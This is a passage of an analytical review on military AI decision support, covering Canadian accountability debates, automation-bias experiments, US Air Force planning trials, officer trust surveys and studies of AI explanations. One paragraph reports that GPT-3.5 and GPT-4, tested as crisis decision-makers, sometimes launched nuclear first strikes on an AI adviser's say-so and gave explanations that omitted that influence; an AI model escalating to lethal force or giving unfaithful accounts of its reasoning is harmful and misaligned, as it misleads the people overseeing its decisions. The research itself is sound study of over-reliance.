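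For targeting software, a claim at the first level might be that it finds rocket stores in a given region when the images are less than a week old, which testers could check. At the second level, the organisation would train its users, monitor the system, log its use and review incidents. At the third, states would exchange information about their military AI and notify each other of accidents. In Marijan's example, a drone strays across a boundary because of a classification error, and the other side mistakes this for the start of an attack. She acknowledges that states have no ready-made model to adopt and that trust by design cannot solve the problem of deliberate deception.

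Her most practical proposal is a "human agency impact assessment" for any AI that influences the use of force, similar to the questionnaire Canada's government introduced in 2019 for automated decisions. Assessors would record how people and software divide the work, the operator's workload, how the system can fail, and who has authority to intervene or abort. For target vetting, they would record the rate of forty files an hour before anyone died. But someone would have to watch reviewers work to learn whether they stop catching errors at forty files an hour or at fifteen, because a questionnaire could not show that.

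Marijan also says more plainly than the other writers who is accountable. After an incident the state must investigate, and "a human commander is accountable". She cites Bode on human agency, but the commander she holds accountable is the kind of person Bode fears will be blamed for a process they cannot control. The two positions are compatible if the commander had the time, information and authority to refuse. Before the system is used, the proposed assessment would have to establish that commanders will have all three.

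### A malfunction with no agreed owner

Experts at a December 2025 workshop could not agree that the commander should be held accountable. The Conference of Defence Associations (CDA) Institute held the workshop with DND support. It covered autonomous systems such as drones and uncrewed vehicles, so its conclusions apply only partly to decision support. The CDA Institute's *The Strategic and Operational Role of Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists points of consensus and contention separately, which makes it better evidence of expert opinion than a summary that presents a single view.

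Participants agreed that Canada should reinforce existing lines of accountability and that autonomous systems should be transparent and explainable. They disagreed about who should be held responsible if a system malfunctioned and killed civilians. Some said the government, for deploying the system without an adequate legal and ethical framework, while others said the commander who authorised the mission. If secret commercial software prevented investigators from learning what went wrong, the manufacturer might be liable, or again the government that bought the product.

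Another view was that no real accountability gap exists, because Canada already has rules of engagement, criteria for releasing weapons and legal reviews of new weapons. On this view, investigators need only ask whether the commander followed the established doctrine and criteria. The commander is responsible if they did not, and otherwise the failure is a technical mishap.

This answer fails in the case the participants were discussing, a malfunction they had defined as unpredictable algorithmic behaviour outside the limits of testing and validation. A commander can follow every rule and still encounter behaviour that no tester foresaw, and if that is called a technical mishap, nobody is held accountable. Responsibility could then fall only on the institution that decided how much testing was enough. The participants also disagreed about how far Canada should streamline its validation and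 safety standards to buy systems faster.

Most participants thought autonomous systems should be able to apply lethal force without human intervention. That conflicts with the 2024 strategy, and in 2022 Araya had described Canada as supporting an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons. The participants concluded that Canada had managed lethal autonomy safely for decades. They pointed to its Halifax-class frigates, which since 1992 have had a mode that engages incoming threats automatically, and to Harpoon anti-ship missiles, which find their own targets after launch. The CDA Institute does not report how often Canadian crews have used either in combat, so the safety record may include very little combat use. An incoming missile is also much easier to classify than a warehouse in a town.

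Workshop participants treated trustworthiness mainly as a property of the system, which engineers test until its results are predictable. But they also wanted Canada to have the power to audit the logic of the software it buys, partly to clarify command responsibility. They asked how well a commander must understand an algorithm before using it, but did not reach an answer.

*Reflections on Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Defence* (Salt, 2025) draws on an earlier Ottawa conference held by Triple Helix, a defence research network. Salt argues that clear guidelines would spare commanders from working out whether a particular use of AI meets accepted standards. This would shift some responsibility to the people who write the guidelines. They would be better placed to take it on than a commander with a few minutes to decide, but they could not assess a specific target, such as a particular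 building.

Salt also reports that company staff often became more comfortable with AI, and more enthusiastic about it, as they grew familiar with it. This is useful evidence about trust in AI, but it doesn't show whether the systems were trustworthy.

### How advice turns into a finding

CIGI and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop on the future of AI and national security on 26 March 2025. About 30 people attended, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. According to Cass-Beggs and da Mota's *AI National Security Scenarios*, participants received a background paper beforehand and considered five scenarios for 2030, ranging from a stall in AI progress to a superintelligence that nobody can control. The organisers chose the scenarios to highlight neglected risks, rather than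 because they were the most likely.

One risk was that people would gradually lose their place in decision-making because institutions adopted too much AI. The recommendations include restricting AI in key military decisions and identifying areas, or thresholds such as a percentage of tasks automated, at which governments may need to limit adoption. Trustworthiness here depends largely on whether people can reliably control the system, with institutional checks to stop one leader or faction from exploiting it. The recommendations make governments responsible for preparing but do not assign responsibility for individual military decisions.

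The report's "overarching finding" is a recommendation that governments prepare for the full range of scenarios, including the possibility of human-level or superhuman AI within five years. The organisers supplied the scenarios, and the key messages drew on background literature as well as the discussion. Cass-Beggs and da Mota call the findings preliminary and note that the text does not necessarily reflect every participant's views.

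In August 2026 the Network for Strategic Analysis (2026) left out those qualifications when it described the exercise as having "concluded governments must prepare now" for such systems within five years. This wording made a possibility worth planning for sound like a forecast, with the Privy Council Office's name attached. The advice may well be right, but supporting it requires evidence about AI progress, which a workshop can discuss but cannot produce.

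Agreement among Canadian reports is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because the reports are not independent of one another. DND funded or supported both the CIGI series and the CDA Institute's workshop, and Marijan's brief builds on Bode's. DND's support did not keep the CDA Institute's report from harshly criticizing the pace of military procurement.

### What the department has put in place

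The Department of National Defence (DND) set up its AI Centre in the summer of 2024. *Enabling the Defence Team for an AI-driven future*, a DND article of 5 June 2026, describes the Centre's work. The Centre provides guidance and "responsible AI frameworks", and is developing and sharing playbooks, case studies and an AI Project Inventory meant to reduce duplication and strengthen oversight. This approach treats trustworthiness as something an institution maintains. The inventory matters for accountability because nobody can answer for a system that headquarters does not know it has.

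The article lists activities but does not report their results. It does not say how many systems are in the inventory, who can refuse one, what happens after an error, or which official would answer for the error. The 2024 strategy promised ethics principles, a risk framework and a directive assigning responsibilities and deadlines, but the article does not show how much any of these has changed what an analyst does with a recommendation.

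The Department of National Defence's *Artificial Intelligence at your fingertips* (2025) tells staff to consider the risks before entering information into a generative AI tool, because hostile outsiders could piece small details together. This danger is separate from automation bias, which concerns how people use a tool's output.

DND also supported a meeting in Ottawa on 9 and 10 February 2026. The programme of the Canadian Global Affairs Institute's *AI in Defence Conference* (2026) lists generals and defence officials alongside staff from Amazon Web Services, Dell, Bell and the AI company Cohere. One session was on accelerating the use of AI across defence, another was on partnerships and a "culture of responsible innovation", and small groups were to work on solutions on the second day. The programme does not record what participants concluded about trust or accountability.

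### Counting what nobody counted

Workshops are good at bringing out concerns, gaps and disagreements. The dispute over malfunctions is itself a finding, because it shows that invited Canadian experts did not agree on the answer to a question an investigator would ask early. The CDA Institute and the scenarios workshop both followed the Chatham House rule, under which nobody may reveal who said what. The rule encourages candour, but readers cannot tell whether a remark came from an experienced officer or a supplier, so they cannot weigh it accordingly.

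No workshop can establish how often operators err. Suppose 30 participants each remember one case in which someone wrongly followed a machine's advice. The error rate would be 10% if those cases came from 300 decisions and 0.01% if they came from 300,000, but the participants' stories would sound the same either way. Participants would also remember dramatic failures better than dull ones, and could hardly report a target that the software missed and nobody noticed.

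This work was not meant to measure anything, but it can help researchers decide what to measure. People who know military staffs will think of factors to vary that experimenters would miss. Several of the Canadian concerns can be tested directly. To examine Bode's claim, researchers could give officers the same target files with and without a machine's ranking, plant errors in some, and count how many each group catches. To test Marijan's assessment, they could raise the number of files per hour until the share of errors caught falls. They could also ask commanders to predict when a system will fail, then compare the predictions with its record, to measure the understanding that the CDA Institute's participants asked about.

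The reply is limited because someone must actually run the tests and because the choice of questions depends on who was invited. The organisers describe their participants as officials, researchers, industry representatives and "key stakeholders", which doesn't establish whether any of them had ever vetted a target. People who buy and sell systems will naturally talk about procurement, and the Canadian reports cover it at length. An analyst might have asked whether anyone would appreciate her rejecting the machine's advice.

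## Experiments and surveys on following machine advice

In an experiment, unlike in a workshop, researchers can deliberately give people wrong advice and count how many follow it. Researchers have run several such experiments on military tasks, mostly with students and members of the public. Other studies time how fast staff can plan with AI or ask officers how far they trust it. Writers often cite these as evidence about reliance on AI, although the studies do not measure it.

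### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, France, Japan, China and Russia, to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. *International Studies Quarterly* published the final version in 2024.

Each person began with five practice rounds, with no time limit and immediate feedback. In the next ten rounds, they had either 10 or 7 seconds, and the picture hid some of the features they needed. After their first answer, they received a message from a supposed team member, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, identifying the aircraft as friendly or hostile. The message also said that the sender had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through it. People could then keep or change their answer. The experimenters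 randomly chose whether the advice was right, and in some rounds they sent none.

Horowitz and Kahn expected that people who knew nothing about AI would distrust it, people who knew a little would rely on it too much, and people who knew a lot would rely on it about as much as they should. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their own understanding. To test this, they built an index of "AI background" from people's familiarity with AI, experience using it and answers to two quiz questions. Among people who received AI advice, the estimated chance of changing an answer was 20% at the bottom of the index, rose to 25%, then fell to 16% at the top.

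The curve is weaker evidence for the theory than it seems. It shows how often people changed their answers, whether the advice was right or wrong, so it mixes corrected mistakes with new ones. Horowitz and Kahn also take their labels for parts of the curve from the theory. They call the 20% rate of changing answers at the bottom of the index "aversion" and the 16% rate at the top "appropriate reliance", even though the rate at the top is lower. Few people scored near the top. The index runs from 0 to 1, but three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31, and only 25 people answered both quiz questions correctly.

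A separate analysis of whether changes helped provides better support. Among people with little confidence in their own ability, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. Those with more AI background were apparently better at telling good advice from bad, the ability that made an analyst useful rather than redundant in the two-judges calculation.

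It is also hard to say how much of this reliance was bias. In the practice rounds, participants got an average of 2.65 out of five right, and guessing would get 2.5. Someone who has just learned that she does no better than chance has little to lose by following a system that has supposedly passed extensive tests. The advice was also no better than chance if the experimenters sent right and wrong advice equally often, and it was no more accurate when the message praised the sender's testing, but participants had no way of knowing this.

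Random advice contradicts a person's first answer half the time, whether or not that answer is correct. People changed their answers in 23% of all rounds with advice. If nearly all of those changes were towards the advice, people switched in almost half of the rounds where it contradicted their first answer.

People who did better in the practice rounds were less likely to change their answers after AI advice. Those who got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores. People showed no general preference for machines. When the message described the adviser as well tested, they changed their answers most often for a human analyst, but when it described the adviser as still in training, they changed them more often for the algorithm.

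### West Point cadets and young civilians

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point. The director of the cadets' compulsory international relations course had emailed 529 of its students and offered a tiny bonus in marks for taking part. The researchers compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

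Cadets followed wrong AI advice less often than civilians. The paper gives two pairs of percentages for this, the second about twice the first. The first pair is the share of all easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong, in which people followed wrong advice. For the second, the researchers counted only easier rounds in which the AI was wrong, and adjusted for sex, age, practice scores, AI background and beliefs about AI.

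| Following wrong AI advice in the easier rounds | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Share of rounds with wrong AI advice, if half the advice was wrong | 7.8% (20 of about 258) | 18.0% (143 of about 796) |
| Estimated chance of following wrong AI advice, after adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The middle row is a simple check on the paper's figures, and it shows that the two pairs agree. Nobody can follow wrong advice in a round where the advice is right, so including those rounds roughly halves the rate. A commander would want the adjusted figures, which show that when the machine was wrong, about one cadet in twelve followed it, against nearly one civilian in five. These estimates rest on 870 rounds, and the cadets' figure could plausibly lie anywhere between 4.4% and 12.1%.

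Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the difference, though they say they cannot prove it. The groups differed in many other ways. The cadets attended an American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries, and 72% of the cadets were men, compared with 43% of the civilians. The civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the cadets' greater AI background must come from those three years. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the civilians.

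The statistical adjustment covers some of these differences but not nationality or the year. It also provides little evidence that knowing about AI protected the cadets, because neither AI background nor practice scores predicted whether a cadet followed wrong advice. Knowledge may still matter, since a simple linear adjustment could miss a curved relationship like the one in the earlier study. But the experiment did not compare cadets with and without AI training.

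Defense One's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, goes further than the evidence, because the study didn't train anyone. Horowitz told the outlet that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". Cadets are also students who have never had to approve forty files an hour at the end of a shift.

Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the message described the adviser as well tested and 4.6% when it described the adviser as still in training. The description made almost no difference to civilians. Kahn and colleagues emphasize this result and take it as a sign of calibrated trust. It shows that cadets pay attention to information about testing, which is useful if the information is true. In the experiment this did not help them, because the adviser described as well tested was right no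 more often than the other. In service, its value would depend on whether suppliers and testing offices described their systems accurately.

Whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst made no significant difference to the cadets. Part of what the study calls automation bias may be a readiness to accept advice from any source.

The design could not detect errors of omission. Every aircraft appeared on the screen, and people without advice had no chance to revise their answers.

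### The 45% who supposedly rejected good advice

Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in 44.4% of the cadets' rounds and 45.1% of the civilians'. They conclude that the cadets were no better than civilians at accepting good advice, and that both groups were much more likely to reject good advice than to follow bad advice. This would matter to an army, because its officers would be wasting most of what a good system could offer.

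The figures cannot mean that. They are again shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice. If half the advice was right, the cadets received good advice in about 258 of their 516 rounds. The 229 rounds that the paper counts as aversion would then mean that the cadets rejected 89% of the good advice. The civilians would have rejected 90%.

The definition probably explains these improbable numbers. The researchers counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer to match it. If a cadet correctly called an aircraft friendly and kept her answer when the algorithm agreed, she seems to have been counted as rejecting correct advice. The paper describes selecting rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but that would have removed about half of them. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in 44% of rounds, there would be about 519 rounds without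 that selection, and the paper has 516.

If the cadets' first answers were right as often as in practice, then about 199 of the 258 good recommendations repeated the answer the cadet had just given. On this rough estimate, cadets rejected about 30 of the remaining 59, or half of the good advice that could have helped them. Those 30 rejections are not many more than the 20 cases in which cadets followed wrong advice, so it is doubtful that aversion was by far the more common failure.

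The same method suggests that civilians rejected about 80% of the good advice they could have used. That estimate is less reliable because it uses practice scores. It would also mean that civilians who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer more often when it was wrong than when it was right, which is hard to believe. Their first answers were probably better in the test than in practice. If they were right 65% of the time, the rejection rate would be about 72%. The cadets' first answers may have been worse under time pressure, and if they were also right 65% of the time, their rejection rate would rise to 68%. The two groups' rejection rates could therefore have been similar or very different. Counting only the rounds in which the first answer was wrong and the advice was right would show which.

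### A nuclear warning that the data did not support

For an undergraduate thesis, *AI-nuclear integration*, Tao tested a harder decision than aircraft identification, which has a visible right answer. Tao asked 113 people to act as decision-makers in five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. For each crisis, they had one minute and 45 seconds to view 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first.

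One group saw only the indicators. The other two also saw a risk assessment that supposedly came from a language model trained on military data, though Tao had written it. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. Of the two groups with AI, one saw it perform reliably all four times, while the other saw it fail once by giving an absurdly high risk for a quiet situation. In the fifth crisis, the indicators looked fairly calm, but the AI put the chance of an attack at 67% and recommended a first strike.

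The launch rate was 31.4% among people whose AI had been reliable, 8.8% among those without AI and 9.1% among those who had seen the AI fail. These percentages are consistent with launches by 11 of 35, three of 34 and four of 44 people, so the headline result depends on about eight extra launches.

People who had seen the system succeed four times out of four had some reason to believe it. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to a record, puts its chance of being right again at five in six. Launching is harder to defend than believing the system, because the system's own estimate left a one-in-three chance that no attack was coming.

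Tao concludes that seeing a failure in training "inoculated" people against automation bias. It did make them less likely to follow this piece of bad advice. But the study included no crisis in which the indicators looked calm and the AI was right to raise the alarm, so the failure may have taught people either to check the AI's advice or only to ignore it. The study also had no group with a human adviser, and 68% of participants reported no significant relevant expertise.

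Tao ran the same survey on two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times in each condition. Without AI advice, neither model launched in the final crisis. With a reliable adviser, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. In five of GPT-3.5's nine launches, its explanation cited the warning data and did not mention the AI's assessment. Both models are now old, and ten runs per condition is a small sample, but the result matters for any headquarters that uses one program to check another, because the second program's agreement may add no independent evidence. Tao recommends running such systems side by side, so that neither receives the other's output.

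### Whether accountability makes people check

Participants in these experiments did not have to answer for their mistakes. Armies hold officers accountable for strikes partly in the hope that they will check the evidence more carefully, and psychologists were testing that idea by the 1990s. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) tested two groups and found that people who saw themselves as accountable were less prone to automation bias.

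In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly scenarios in which they could make errors of both omission and commission. Telling pilots that they would be accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who reported feeling accountable performed better, regardless of what the experimenters had told them.

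The second finding is a correlation that the researchers looked for afterwards. Careful pilots may tend both to feel responsible and to check their instruments, so the feeling may not cause the checking. Professional pilots also answer for their flying every day, so an experimenter telling them they are accountable may add little, whereas the idea could be new to a student.

In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates did a simulated combat identification task with a decision aid that was either 60% or 80% accurate. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those whom the experimenters had made accountable.

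These results suggest that naming a vetting officer as accountable in a directive may not change how she works, because she already knows that a wrong strike could end her career. What she feels accountable for may matter more. If her superiors ask only how many files she cleared, she could feel accountable and still check less.

### Battle management trials

The US Air Force has tested AI planning tools with serving operators in a series of trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In the second trial, according to Breaking Defense (2025), staff using traditional methods produced three plans for striking a set of targets in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. The AI tools produced plans at about 400 times the rate, but some of their plans would not have worked.

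The third trial, in September 2025, tested tools from six companies and an in-house team with American, Canadian and British operators. In the Air Force's official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People working without the tools took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard.

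The comparison sets the best of several tools against people in general, under conditions that suited the tool. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the trial, listed its limits in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put operators under stress and gave them unfamiliar problems. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, which people forgot under pressure. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all the data so that its software could read it. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

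More important for reliance, the figures compare software with people, but a commander needs to know what people do with the software's plans. If a tool offers ten plans, each with an independent 97% chance of being valid, about one batch in four will contain at least one invalid plan. An officer who spends two minutes checking each plan needs 20 minutes for the batch, roughly as long as the operators took to plan without help. If she skips the checks, she saves that time but risks choosing an invalid plan. Henley does not report how many invalid plans operators caught.

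Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who began as a sceptic, said that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that this increased her trust in the system. Her description suggests she saw the plans as drafts to improve, which is a sensible way to use them. The account does not show whether she would have recognised a bad plan.

Air University's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that Air Force researchers recorded operators' performance, workload and teaming during the second trial. The researchers concluded that AI can speed up decisions while keeping humans "at the center of the process". This conclusion does not show how many errors those humans would have stopped, though the recorded data could help answer that question.

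*USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment* (Host, 2026) describes a larger trial, held in May 2026, that linked three kinds of tool. The tools categorised possible targets and other entities, matched forces to them and generated plans. Ohlund reported much faster decisions before analysis of the data was complete. When tools work in sequence, a mistake by the first can pass through the others. For example, if the first had labelled the flour warehouse a rocket store, the last could have produced a valid plan for bombing it.

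Edwards (2026), in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, reports on another trial, in which a Space Force officer led a crew that included Air Force battle managers. Officials said workload data supported their view that both services have the same difficulty absorbing complex information quickly. Lower workload could give operators time to check the machine's advice, but they could also use that time to approve more of it.

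### What officers and cadets say they trust

Surveys can reach people who rarely take part in experiments. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers in October 2023 at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which educate many future generals and admirals. Most of the officers surveyed were aged between 36 and 55.

Lushenko used a conjoint experiment, in which people rate invented products with randomly varied features so that researchers can estimate how much each feature matters. Each officer read about a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology, then rated their trust in nine versions of it on a scale from one to five. The versions differed in nine features, including purpose, precision, degree of autonomy, civilian deaths, soldiers saved and regulation.

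Officers clearly trusted AI more when it was more precise. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.59 for moderately precise AI and 0.70 for the most precise, a difference of a little under half a point on the original five-point scale. Using the AI to collect intelligence rather than to carry out strikes raised trust by 0.07, or just over a quarter of a point. Officers also trusted AI more when humans kept some control and when international rules governed it. They were cautious but not hostile, since even moderately precise AI scored above the midpoint.

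Because these features varied at random, it is reasonable to say that they caused the differences in ratings. It is less clear what the ratings measure. Lushenko presents the work as a study of strategic decision-making, but the scenario describes a technology on the ground, in the air or in space, and does not show an officer receiving its advice. Officers are also told how many civilians died and how far the AI helped the mission, which an officer deciding whether to rely on a recommendation would not yet know.

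Similar concerns seem to appear among senior British officers, whose attitudes depended on largely the same factors, according to research Lushenko cites. *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024), by Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, examines the common assumption that cadets will readily trust AI in future wars. Kahn and colleagues conclude from that work that cadets are optimistic about what AI can do but discerning about its use, and Lushenko adds that service members distinguish between AI on the battlefield and AI in the war room. For *Empirical Data on Attitudes Toward Autonomous Systems* (2025), Galliott, Baggiarini and Rupka surveyed Australian cadets because they expect that generation to be the first to deploy autonomous systems systematically.

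### Why stated trust may not predict reliance

The West Point experiment measured both attitudes and behaviour. Cadets reported slightly more trust in AI than civilians did (0.61 versus 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1), yet they followed wrong advice less than half as often. In the statistical model, a person's trust score did not predict whether they followed wrong advice.

One reason is that the score combined seven broad statements, such as that AI is exciting, that it is sinister and that organisations use it unethically. Only one was about whether AI is more accurate than humans. Among civilians, those who agreed with it outnumbered those who disagreed by 26.6 percentage points, while among cadets those who disagreed were ahead by 6.9 points. A cadet can find AI exciting and still doubt that it has identified an aircraft correctly. Questions about a particular system and task might predict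 behaviour better.

General attitudes toward AI have some influence. In the nine-country study, Horowitz and Kahn found that people with above-average trust in AI responded much more to the claim that an algorithm had passed extensive tests, while people with low trust mostly disregarded it.

Military life adds reasons why trust and reliance may differ. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) reports that officers may approve AI that they do not trust. Lushenko points out elsewhere that officers may have to adopt a system once their superiors have chosen it, and that commanders shape how their subordinates behave. Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology in the belief that it will perform as expected. This definition does not account for use under orders, because an officer who is ordered to use a system has not made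 that judgment about it.

Pressure can also lead officers to overstate their trust in AI. An officer whose service is promoting AI may say in a survey that she trusts it, then quietly redo the analysis by hand.

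## Whether explanations improve decisions

An officer who doubts a program's analysis can redo it by hand, but then the program has saved her no work. An explanation should let her check the analysis faster. If she can see why the software labelled a building a munitions store, she ought to be able to accept a sound label quickly and catch a bad one. Experiments give this idea limited support, and in several of them explanations made people trust the advice more without helping them notice when it was wrong.

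### Who the explanation is for

Canada's 2024 defence strategy asks for explanations "where possible", but what an explanation should contain depends on who will use it.

A sailor who has ten seconds to decide whether a fast boat is attacking her ship has no time to read a paragraph of explanation. She needs the one or two observations behind the alarm, such as the boat's course and speed, in a form she can compare with what she sees from the deck. She also needs a clear warning when conditions, such as heavy rain, differ from those in which engineers tested the system.

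The reasons behind a single label hardly help a commander who must approve a type of use, such as a brigade's use of an image classifier to find vehicles in a desert. He needs the classifier's error rates for that terrain and season, the known ways it fails, and evidence of how often analysts catch the failures. The evidence must also concern the system the brigade will use, because people tend to carry trust over from one AI to another. Duan and colleagues (2024) observed this in an experiment where 45 people worked on reconnaissance photographs with a simulated AI teammate. Romeo and Conti (2025) also describe it in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, their review of 35 experiments.

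An investigator starts work after the decision and may have months to find out what data the system received, which version was running, what appeared on the screen and what the operator opened before approving. An explanation is useful to her only if it is true, no matter how persuasive it is.

### How the main kinds of explanation work

A confidence score is usually a by-product of classification. An image classifier computes a raw score for each of its categories, then converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. For example, a building might get raw scores of 3 for "munitions store", 1 for "commercial warehouse" and 0 for "barn". The standard conversion, called softmax, raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so the analyst sees 84% for "munitions store".

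The 84% score rates "munitions store" against the classifier's two other categories and is not a measured chance that the building holds rockets. The three scores would add up to 1 even if the building were a school, a category this classifier lacks. To find out how often such a score is right, testers must collect many buildings with scores near 84% and count how many were munitions stores. If only 60 in 100 were, the classifier is overconfident. The count might also differ in another country.

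One method of finding which parts of an image matter most to a classifier covers one small patch at a time and records how far the classifier's score falls. A "heatmap" then shows in red the areas where covering the image lowered the score most. If the software labels a shape in a drone image as a tank, the heatmap may highlight the turret, which can reassure the analyst even though an inflatable decoy has a turret too. The heatmap shows which areas affected the score, but the analyst has to guess why. It also draws her attention away from the rest of the image, where a second vehicle may be standing under a net. Software that works with numbers can list the features that moved the score most, such as a vehicle's speed or route, but the list doesn't explain why they mattered either.

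A system can also support a label by retrieving similar past cases. It turns each recording into a list of numbers and looks for the stored recordings whose lists are closest. A sonar operator who asks about a faint contact might see five earlier contacts, four of them labeled "submarine". But some stored case is always the closest, even if none is much like the new one. The old labels may also be wrong, particularly if nobody confirmed them. If a damage report had wrongly recorded a flour warehouse as a destroyed rocket store, the system could later retrieve it as a precedent for striking another flour warehouse.

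Links to source documents are useful where a language model summarises reports. The software searches a document store, passes relevant extracts to the model and instructs it to cite them. A summary might state that an enemy battalion has moved to a bridge and link to two reports. The links make the summary quicker to check, but they show only that the reports exist. One report may describe only a possible move, or both may rely on the same informant. If the search missed a third report that contradicts them, the summary will not link to it.

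Language models, which generate text by repeatedly predicting a likely next piece, can also write out reasons. Reasoning models write intermediate steps before they answer, and any language model can write an explanation afterwards. A logistics officer might ask why a model recommended the northern road for a fuel convoy and read that the bridges there are stronger. Even if that is true, the strength of the bridges may have played no part in the recommendation, which might have depended on a phrase in the officer's request.

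### What happens when people receive explanations

Romeo and Conti reviewed experiments from 2015 to 2025 and concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users but often fail to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. The experiments involved 19,774 people, but this total overstates the evidence on explanations because 9,000 of them took part in Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment, which gave no reasons for individual answers. Romeo and Conti also selected studies of over-reliance and left out conference papers, so their review can show that explanations fail under some conditions, but not how well they work on average.

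Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) tested heatmaps by giving 92 radiologists AI advice on mammograms. The heatmaps improved accuracy only when the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the heatmaps tended to encourage over-diagnosis, probably because radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the others. The overall differences between groups were not significant, so the experiment is weak evidence that heatmaps do harm, but it also offers little support for using them to protect against bad advice.

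Other kinds of explanation did no better at helping people find errors. Cabitza and colleagues (2023) tested 12 radiologists and 44 cardiologists and found that explanations increased trust in the AI without improving diagnoses. Naiseh and colleagues (2023) gave four types of explanation, including similar examples and accounts of what would have changed the answer, to 41 people screening chemotherapy prescriptions. None significantly improved their ability to detect wrong recommendations. Vered and colleagues (2023) compared explanations of single outputs with explanations of the whole system in two studies, with 296 and 424 people, and argued that explanations reinforced unwarranted trust.

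Both complex and simple explanations can cause problems. In a hiring experiment with 1,403 people, Cecil and colleagues (2024) found that complex explanations added to mental load and made the information harder to use. But when Jacobs and colleagues (2021) asked 220 psychiatrists to choose antidepressants with AI advice, the simplest explanations were the most misleading when the advice was wrong.

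Greater agreement can still raise accuracy if the advice is usually right. Suppose an explanation made the analyst in the two-judges calculation follow 90% of the good advice she disagreed with instead of 80%, and 40% of the bad advice instead of 30%. The final answer would be right 92.25% of the time, up from 90.75%. But she is there to catch the program's errors, and she would catch fewer of them. Ordering her to follow the program more often could also achieve the same gain. If the program were used in a region where it was wrong in most of their disagreements, the same explanation would reduce accuracy.

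Some measures of success don't show when an explanation has made a decision worse. Benk and Sokol note that researchers have used how often people follow AI predictions to measure both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance. By that measure alone, an explanation that persuaded an analyst to accept a wrong label would count as an improvement.

### When checking becomes cheaper

Explanations have helped where they made a wrong answer easy to spot. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tested 731 people on mazes and found that explanations could reduce over-reliance under certain conditions. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, so an easy explanation is most useful when the task is hard. In a maze, for example, finding the way out may take minutes, but anyone can follow a marked route and see whether it crosses a wall.

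In some parts of targeting, an explanation can help an analyst check the system's output. She can quickly compare a building's outline with its coordinates, and a line on the screen reading "newest image: March" would show her that a file is out of date. But a list of reasons why a warehouse probably holds rockets won't let her check what is inside. For that question, a button that requests a new image may be more useful than an explanation.

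How a screen combines information also affects how much people check. Kupfer and colleagues (2023) had 93 people select job candidates with an AI dashboard. Those who checked the recommendations more thoroughly decided more accurately. People checked more after a warning that the system could be wrong, but stressing their responsibility had no significant effect, much like telling pilots that they were accountable. They checked less when the dashboard showed one overall score instead of separate scores for education, skills and personality, although their decisions were no worse. A target list with a single number beside each building resembles the single-score dashboard.

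### Answering before seeing the advice

Another approach changes when people see the AI's advice. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) asked 199 people to choose substitutes for ingredients in meals. Some received AI advice with a simple explanation or a statement of uncertainty. Others had to ask for the advice, wait for it, or give their own answer before seeing it and then decide whether to change that answer. These more demanding designs significantly reduced over-reliance when the AI was wrong, and did about as well as the simple ones when it was right. Romeo and Conti report the three designs together, so the result does not show how much answering first helped on its own.

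Agudo and colleagues (2024) tested that order more directly in two studies, in which 80 and 160 people judged whether a defendant was guilty. Those who saw the AI's assessment before forming their own were significantly more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. But the doctors in Cabitza's experiments made more accurate diagnoses overall when they saw the AI's advice first, even though its wrong advice also influenced them more. Doctors who answered first sometimes kept their own wrong answers when the AI disagreed, and sometimes became too trusting when it agreed.

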